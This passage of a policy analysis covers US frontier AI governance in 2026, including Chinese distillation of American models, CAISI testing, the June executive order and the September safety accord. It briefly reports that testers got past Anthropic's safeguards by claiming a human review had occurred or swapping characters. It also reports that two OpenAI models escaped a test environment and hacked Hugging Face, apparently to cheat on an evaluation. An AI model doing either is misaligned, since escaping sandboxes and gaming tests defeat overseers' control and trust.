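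American developers block users in China, so the companies allegedly sent requests through resellers and intermediaries that hid the requests' origin. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has greatly shortened their development times.

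The agencies report that Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor of Anthropic, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot had copied some of its abilities within three months, even though the US government had taken Fable 5 off the market for 18 days of that time.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that China's progress was "the result of high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but it defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. It accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation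 claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*, 2026).

Distillation is common, as the commerce ministry says, and not illegal in itself, but the Chinese companies' alleged use of it violated American developers' terms of use. Independent evidence also contradicts the claim of pure self-reliance. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

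Distillation's contribution is less certain. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September.

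The accusation weakens one of Abiri's best-known examples, DeepSeek's roughly $6 million training cost. Abiri cites it as proof that clever methods can replace expensive hardware, while acknowledging that the full development cost was probably much higher. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. But if they are right, DeepSeek's copying strengthens Abiri's broader claim that leads do not last because rivals can copy a model soon after its release.

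Distilling American models saves Chinese developers time and computing power that they can use for their own research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concluded that these developers "can never get ahead of us", which is true of any that only copy. But a slightly weaker model can still be dangerous. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Chinese military researchers have already trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

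### Do rules cost enough speed to matter?

Testing and paperwork probably cost a frontier developer less than 1% of what it spends on a model, which supports Abiri's doubts about regulatory drag. But much of Abiri's own evidence comes from other industries. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later years, which shows that a well-funded regulator with firm deadlines can work much faster. Drug review is still a poor model for AI, because the time horizons METR measures would grow nearly sevenfold during a 9.9-month review.

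Abiri also credits California's quota for zero-emission cars with helping to create Tesla. The quota required carmakers to sell a new product and so created demand for it, whereas a duty to test AI models creates no comparable market. Another piece of evidence is a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but it was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency.

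The comparison with Europe is more useful. Abiri relies on the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If Bradford is right, copying Europe's digital rules would not by itself reproduce that weakness in the United States. But her argument concerns the whole technology sector over many years, so it cannot show how much a particular restriction would slow frontier companies.

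Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, America's main banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Abiri's: rules need not slow AI development much, but a long review or a mandatory pause would.

### Does being first make a country safer?

Abiri expects lightly governed AI to bring disinformation and cyberattacks first, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Abiri argues that the best defences against each depend on regulation. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. In Abiri's view, the best defences against such images would include labels recording where a picture came from, disclosure duties for online platforms, and liability for platforms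 that ignore foreseeable harm.

This evidence shows that AI is dangerous more clearly than it shows that one country's rules would reduce the danger. American law will not stop a foreign propagandist from using a foreign model or one whose weights are already public. Abiri accepts that many of these risks need international rules, but gives little advice for a government whose rival refuses to agree to any. The paper also contains an error on an important point. To show that dangerous models escape control, Abiri writes that the weights of Llama 3 leaked within days. But Meta published those weights itself, and the source Abiri cites describes the leak of the first LLaMA model in 2023.

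Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows how being first can help, because the chosen defenders could start fixing software flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. If a hostile state had built such a model first, it could have used the same flaws for attacks. However, the benefit came from restricting access, since attackers would have had Mythos as early as defenders if Anthropic had sold it to everyone on the first day.

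The June order reflects the same idea. It directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse, which companies can join voluntarily, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. A lead of a few months can make a country safer if the country uses that time for work like this.

### Rules that protect a lead and rules that spend it

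Stealing a model's weights would help a rival far more than distillation does, because the rival would have the complete model immediately, without having to train an imitation. It would still need chips to run the model, so America would keep its advantage in computing power, but a single large data centre could run many copies.

A security duty may slow development and still preserve more of the lead than it uses up. Suppose that a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If *L* is the lead in days, *p* is the amount by which the duty reduces the yearly chance of theft, and *d* is the number of days of progress it costs each year, the duty is worthwhile for the race when

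*d* < *p* × *L*.

If the lead is 180 days and the duty cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10%, it saves an expected 18 days a year. It protects the lead as long as it slows development by less than 18 days a year. If the lead is 60 days, the duty saves only six. Nobody knows the real chance of theft, but the formula implies that people who oppose security duties because of the race should accept more delay to prevent theft if they think the lead is more durable.

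Companies are unlikely to provide enough of this protection on their own, because most of the harm from a theft would fall on others. The June order makes it national policy to protect American "intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries", but it does not require developers to secure their weights. If a capable state can still steal from developers, the country could lose the lead that light regulation is meant to protect.

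Defences against distillation should slow developers even less. The three security agencies recommend that developers watch for unusual patterns of use, subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers, and share information about those copiers. These measures would burden some honest customers but hardly interrupt research.

Waiting periods can reduce a country's lead, but a hold on release reduces it much less than a pause in development, which stops the leader's progress directly. Research continues during a hold. The developer loses sales, but foreign companies cannot distil a model they have no access to, so a short hold might even help preserve the national lead.

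How much of its lead a country would lose by pausing depends on why its rival is progressing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) want American companies to slow down together to leave more time for safety work. They divide China's AI capabilities into those it develops itself and those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. If American developers paused, China would stop gaining some of the second kind.

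Suppose the United States leads by six months, both countries normally advance at the same rate, and American developers pause for three months. If China's progress doesn't depend on new American models, the lead falls to three months. If a third of it does, China advances only two months during the pause and the lead falls to four. China would slow by less than this at first, because its developers could keep learning from models already on the market. Stronger defences against distillation would reduce that copying too, so a government that wants the option of a pause has a reason to put them in place beforehand.

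## How do voluntary arrangements with the US government work?

The American government sees most frontier models before release only because their developers let it. A developer can cooperate in three main ways. It can let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examine its models. It can give security agencies up to 30 days with a model that is very good at hacking. Or it can promise to set up safety controls and have outsiders audit them, as six companies did in September 2026. None of these arrangements lets the government block a release, but some laws do, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. A developer that refuses to cooperate therefore has to consider what officials might do instead.

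### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

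The Trump administration kept the testing but changed the institute's name and the terms of its agreements. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the new name as a move away from regulation "under the guise of national security", according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). CAISI renegotiated its two existing agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

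Meta had not signed an agreement, although SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. In late June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers with only the public version might learn only that it refuses to write an attack. This version lets them see what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards or stole the weights. Testers also need the ordinary version to find out how easily a user can get past the safeguards. In earlier tests of Anthropic's models, testers could get past them by claiming that a human review had taken place or by replacing some characters with others. Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses.

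By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The total does not show how many models the government saw before release, because the agreements also cover post-release tests and CAISI may have evaluated the same model more than once.

The evaluations focus on abilities that matter for national security. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. But Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that CAISI's own experts do not necessarily have access to classified information or the hacking expertise of the intelligence agencies. Without that knowledge, a tester could underrate a model that had found a new way into a system whose importance was known only to the NSA.

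CAISI also has no permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it or change its role without asking Congress. Its leadership has been unstable too. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the post of director after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him.

The public sees little of CAISI's work. Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the June 2026 order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Without those reports, outsiders rely mostly on what the companies choose to publish about the tests.

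### What the June 2026 order provides

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for government testing, which covers only hacking ability. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to set up the following process with help from other departments:

1. Officials develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
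2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

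A model that could help design a biological weapon but wrote poor attack code would not be covered. CAISI could still test it under the separate agreements.

Because the threshold is secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass it, and they had no chance to comment publicly on the criteria, as Ropes & Gray note. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes the tests as something "against which industry may assess their models". But the order only lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which does not guarantee that a company can run the tests itself.

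Ordinary customers may also wait longer than 30 days. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public usually gets it later, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. If a developer finishes a model on 1 September and gives the government the full 30 days, trusted partners get it on 1 October. If they then have it to themselves for three weeks, the public gets it on 22 October, 51 days after the developer finished it. But the delay can be much shorter. A developer could give the government access while still running its own final tests, and the order doesn't require it to use all 30 days.

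Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. Insider risk is the danger that a government employee or contractor leaks or misuses the model. A limit on use could stop an agency from using a test copy for its regular work. The order only names these subjects and leaves officials and developers to negotiate the details.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this statement applies only to that section, and the order's general provisions preserve the powers that other laws give to agencies. The June export controls on Anthropic's models therefore did not contradict the order.

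The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company could not sue under the order alone if officials broke the promise about licensing or failed to keep a model confidential. It would need a separate contract or another law, so the exact wording of its agreement with the government matters.

### How 90 days became 30

The White House began drafting the order after Anthropic revealed Mythos. By then the government was controlling access to that model case by case. It had blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cites, but had not examined OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 as closely. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 and found it almost as capable as Mythos. A common procedure would have given the government a reason to treat the two companies alike.

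Officials disagreed about how strict the procedure should be and who should run it. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government license AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, while the intelligence agencies wanted responsibility for them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos.

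SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House sent companies a draft late on 19 May and invited executives to watch President Trump sign it two days later. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported voluntary vetting. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters urged him to go further and require government testing and approval. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% favoured government testing before release and 87% favoured a power to block models that threatened national security.

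Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. His former AI adviser David Sacks, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had reportedly indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose the plan, but he now argued that companies were already cooperating, that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

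People involved gave other explanations too. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a *Politico* report that leading chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies. An industry source objected that the Treasury had no obvious expertise in software flaws, and that a 90-day review might stop companies from sharing models with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

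Gizmodo also published the draft, so it is possible to check what changed before Trump signed the order on 2 June.

| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Ruled out in the same words |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
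| Treasury's role | Joint lead | Joint lead |
| Commerce Department's role | Officials consult the director of NIST | Officials consult the commerce secretary, acting through that director |

Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) confirms both changes using a separate outline and an earlier copy of the draft. Some early accounts made the draft look harsher than it was. SiliconANGLE, for example, reported that it called for developers to submit models at least 90 days before release, but the leaked text set 90 days as the maximum.

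The shorter review period cut the possible delay by two-thirds, but it dealt with only part of what Sacks feared. The draft he opposed already ruled out mandatory licensing, and a later president can replace any executive order. The Treasury also kept the role the industry source had questioned. Since the length of the review was the main thing that changed, it was probably the objection that mattered most, or at least the easiest to meet.

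The model in the earlier illustration earns $10 billion a year. Cutting the wait by 60 days would save its developer up to $1.6 billion in lost sales, or about $330 million if customers would have moved 80% of that spending to an older model. These figures assume that the government would have used the whole period and that the model was otherwise ready to sell.

The cut also reduced security somewhat. Agencies want time to repair their own systems, as well as to test the model, before other people get it, and repairing thousands of computers can take longer than testing one model. OpenAI's 13-day wait in June suggests that testers can do useful work in much less than 30 days. Banks and hospitals lose less from the cut than agencies do, because they can receive the model afterwards as trusted partners and the order sets no limit on how long that stage lasts.

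### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The order left most practical details to the voluntary framework, due by 1 August. In early July, officials and companies were discussing benchmarks, timetables, and who should get new models in the United States and abroad. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that an announcement might come within a week.

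The White House did not release a public version. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete and had met the deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review the framework. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) called the document a draft and was unsure whether it was final, so officials may still have been open to changes.

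Cooperation did not depend on the framework. Google, for example, announced on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from the order, which lists the subjects it should cover, including how a developer finds out whether its model qualifies, how the government must protect a model during the 30 days, and how trusted partners are chosen. The companies at the meeting also discussed open-source models, but sources gave Axios no details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). This gap is important because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot limit the model to trusted partners.

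The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because they could show a foreign state which attacks worry the NSA most, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold.

The framework itself is not classified, but the White House chose to withhold it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This secrecy is harder to defend, because standard confidentiality terms or a review timetable would be of little use to a hacker, but a developer that had not attended the meeting would need them to plan a launch. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

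Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the tests are any good. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, complained that the public cannot see the benchmarks or the results, and does not know which companies and organisations helped shape the framework (AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). The government could answer part of this criticism by publishing the procedure and a list of participants while keeping the tests classified. It had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

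In August, nobody outside the process, including allied governments, knew whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner. The question soon became urgent for Britain.

### Should American agencies test first?

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), *Politico* reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

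Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had not given its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute, and its announcement described the model as available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. The request had no stated legal force, but Anthropic had an obvious reason not to refuse, since it had lost two products to export controls in June.

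Each additional organisation with access to a model is another place from which someone could leak or steal it. If the model has found serious flaws in American government software, officials also have a reason to repair them before others get access. These are reasonable arguments for giving the government a short head start.

But testing in sequence takes longer. If American and British testers each need three weeks, they can finish in three weeks by working simultaneously, or in six if the British have to wait. A developer that did not want to delay its launch might skip the British tests and lose a second opinion from what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The request was also hard to reconcile with the original 2024 agreements, under which the American and British institutes planned to work closely on feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic.

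The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the *Telegraph* reported that American developers could again give the British institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode delayed developers only briefly, but it showed that the industry source's worry in May about sharing models with allies was justified, even with the shorter 30-day period.

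### The September 2026 accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 works differently from the testing arrangements because the government does not examine any models under it. Companies promise to check themselves and to pay an outsider to check them too. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company made four commitments:

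1. Put in place "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's abilities and alignment and prevent it from hacking into other systems.
2. Give an internal team enough authority to check that the controls work.
3. Hire an independent external auditor to assess the controls.
4. Set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external auditors.

This structure resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with managers, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee each reviewing them. Accountants have detailed standards for correct accounts, but auditors of AI safety controls have much less guidance. The value of the third commitment therefore depends on standards that the companies had not yet written when they signed.

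Trump signed the accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is separate from CAISI's testing programme, since Microsoft had joined that programme in May and Meta, which signed the accord, was still outside it in June.

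The companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what they agreed to in the accord. Its main effect on them may be to add outside auditors and a duty to report to the board. The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, although Trump said about ten people would sit on a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise".

The accord leaves room for binding rules later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Zuckerberg also described it as a start. But Trump said on the day of the signing that he would never stifle AI's growth, and he continued to oppose federal legislation. Congress had not agreed on a bill either. Companies therefore had reason to expect the commitments to remain voluntary for some time, though a later government might turn them into law.

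Trump's new AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has since taken charge of the details. According to The Straits Times, the task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Incident reporting is not one of the four commitments, so this was an early sign that officials might ask for more than the companies had signed up to.

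The accord set no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting with the task force, the White House announced the deadlines that the six companies had accepted. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
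| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are close, and anyone can check whether a company has announced a plan on time. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January for minimum standards to check the controls against. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any outsider had judged whether its controls worked. The commitment to the board meeting is weaker still, because the companies agreed only to aim for it.

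### What companies gain and give up

The table shows the main exchange in each arrangement, including the cybersecurity clearinghouse that the June order created to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

| Arrangement | What a company gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | Expert testing before launch, and one main contact in the government | Control over who sees its unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards |
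| June 2026 framework | A say in choosing trusted partners, and credibility with security agencies | Up to 30 days of access before partners get the model, and some freedom to choose its first customers |
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse | Early information about software flaws | Exclusive knowledge of the flaws it finds, and some legal privacy |
| September 2026 accord | A public record of cooperation, and a part in setting the first standards | Audit fees, staff time, and freedom to keep safety problems from its board and an outsider |

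Companies join for different reasons, but all of them gain some influence over what the government comes to consider safe AI. SecureWorld warns that a process partly shaped by the companies under review will tend to reflect their interests as well as the public's. Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, a software security firm, adds that government testing can increase demand for security products, which some of the same companies sell.

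When a company voluntarily shares its model with CAISI for testing, the government may use what it learns to justify compulsory action. For example, the official in charge of the June export controls said that CAISI's analysis was behind them. Developers may therefore hesitate to share their most worrying results, but hiding a dangerous ability could provoke a much harsher response if officials discovered it later.

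The June framework affects a developer's existing contracts as well as its launch date. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* advises developers to consider whether their agreements with partners allow them to take part, and advises businesses that build products on these models to work out how a period of government access could delay their own plans. Ropes & Gray think that foreign developers could also raise security concerns in their home countries by giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

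The clearinghouse creates a different legal problem for companies that report a flaw and do not fix it quickly, because someone who later sues over an attack might obtain the report as evidence. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect participants, but Ropes & Gray advises companies to confirm that it covers what they share.

Declining to take part also has disadvantages. When most of an industry follows a voluntary practice, courts and customers may begin to treat it as the normal level of care. A company that had refused testing would then find it harder to defend itself after an accident. It would also attract attention from officials, as Meta did in June when its main competitors had already signed.

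Smaller businesses have less choice, because they do not decide who becomes a trusted partner. Suppose two security firms compete for the same customers and only one gets a powerful new model three weeks early. That firm can find and fix flaws that its competitor cannot yet see, and advertise the results. Choosing trusted partners will sometimes favor one firm over another in this way, whatever the reason for the choice, even though the White House promises in its fact sheet that the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

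## What do the companies ask for, and why do they differ?

Most frontier developers now accept federal testing of their strongest models. They disagree about whether a law should require it and whether states should keep their own AI laws. Anthropic wants Congress to make testing compulsory and let states go further. OpenAI and Google asked in 2025 for federal law to override state rules, though OpenAI has since asked California to make its law stricter. Meta and Nvidia have resisted regulation more than the others. Each company's position fits its business interests fairly well, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions have shifted after security incidents and public criticism.

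### Where eight companies stand

| Company | Federal testing | State AI laws | EU code of practice | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI agreement since 2024 | Sought preemption in 2025, then a stricter California law in 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | CAISI agreement since 2024; wants testing required by law | Wants a federal minimum that states can exceed | Signed | Signed |
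| Google | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | Sought preemption in 2025 | Signed, with objections | Signed |
| Microsoft | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | Its lobbyists backed a ban on state AI laws in 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI (SpaceX) | CAISI agreement since May 2026 | Sued California in 2025 over a law on disclosing training data | Signed the safety and security chapter only | Signed |
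| Meta | No CAISI agreement by late June 2026 | Its lobbyists backed a ban on state AI laws in 2025 | Refused | Signed |
| Nvidia | Not among the five companies with announced agreements in May 2026 | Opposes separate rules in each state | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Not among the five companies with announced agreements in May 2026 | Its lobbyists backed a ban on state AI laws in 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |

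A company can have an agreement with CAISI without wanting testing to be mandatory. Anthropic is the clearest supporter of a legal requirement. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in late November that "there is no path forward without regulation". The quoted remark does not specify which rules Microsoft would accept. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House event at which other companies signed the accord.

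The largest technology companies took similar positions on preemption in 2025. Google asked the White House to override "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget. The *Financial Times* reported in June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state AI laws for ten years. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

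The companies disagreed more about the EU code. OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025, as CIO Dive notes, and so did Anthropic, which praised its emphasis on transparency. Google signed but warned that the code and the AI Act could slow approvals, expose trade secrets and depart from existing copyright law. xAI accepted the safety and security chapter but called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta's Joel Kaplan rejected the whole code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

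Business interests explain much of the difference. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell AI services in every American state, so each additional set of rules adds to their costs. Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, so it cannot easily promise to control who uses them. Nvidia sells chips, and a legal cap on computing power would directly reduce its sales. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their own models and can cut off customers who misuse them, so they can more easily accept duties to monitor customers.

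### Testing in exchange for relief from state laws

OpenAI made the best-known offer. In March 2025 its vice president for global affairs proposed to the White House that AI companies voluntarily share their models and knowledge with the federal government in return for protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security" (Lehane, 2025). Lehane cited California's vetoed S.B. 1047 as an example of such rules and counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year.

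Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would run a single "front door" to the government, perhaps by reworking the US AI Safety Institute. Officials would test models on secure federal premises and share classified intelligence about threats with the companies. The companies would also find it easier to win government contracts. The offer covered both start-ups and large developers. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress, so the White House could not grant its main request.

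Five months later, OpenAI proposed a version that needed no act of Congress. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Governor Newsom, Lehane asked California to treat a developer as complying with state requirements if it signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified on both counts, because it had just announced that it would sign the code and already had an agreement with CAISI.

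Lehane's best argument was that CAISI can run tests that a state cannot, because some of them depend on classified information. Two agencies repeating one test would waste money. But CAISI's tests and S.B. 53, the California bill then before the legislature, had different purposes. CAISI looks for dangerous abilities and publishes little, while the bill would require companies to publish their safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Signing a voluntary agreement also proves little about a company's later conduct, and the company can leave it. *The Safe Harbor Trap* called the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning a search for the least demanding set of rules.

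The government adopted the testing part of OpenAI's idea through CAISI, but the centre is a weak substitute for state oversight. According to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, the centre's operating budget was $15 million in July 2026, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year to carry out the administration's AI Action Plan.

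The companies did not get broad relief from state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order intended to curb them, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating. Newsom signed S.B. 53 in September 2025 without the broad exemption that OpenAI had requested. As a narrower concession, the law lets a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard, if California accepts that standard as equivalent.

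OpenAI then changed direction. In August 2026 it asked California to extend S.B. 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure the whole development process. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. In the meantime, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation.

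OpenAI had never objected to state law on every subject. In a letter that same month, OpenAI (2026) supported a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots. Its 2025 requests targeted state rules on frontier safety, where the company could point to federal testing as an alternative.

Two federal proposals from 2026, the FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, have since revived the exchange in a different form. Both would override state laws on frontier AI but require outside evaluation instead. That is a better bargain for the public than OpenAI's, because a developer could not withdraw from the evaluation. How much better depends on how demanding the federal rules are.

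### What refusing the government's terms cost Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon helps explain its caution about government power. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Officials had normally reserved that label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries.

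The Pentagon held that it must be able to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate. A commander does need to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets without human control. It also argued that AI could combine scattered, legally available data into a form of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

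Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

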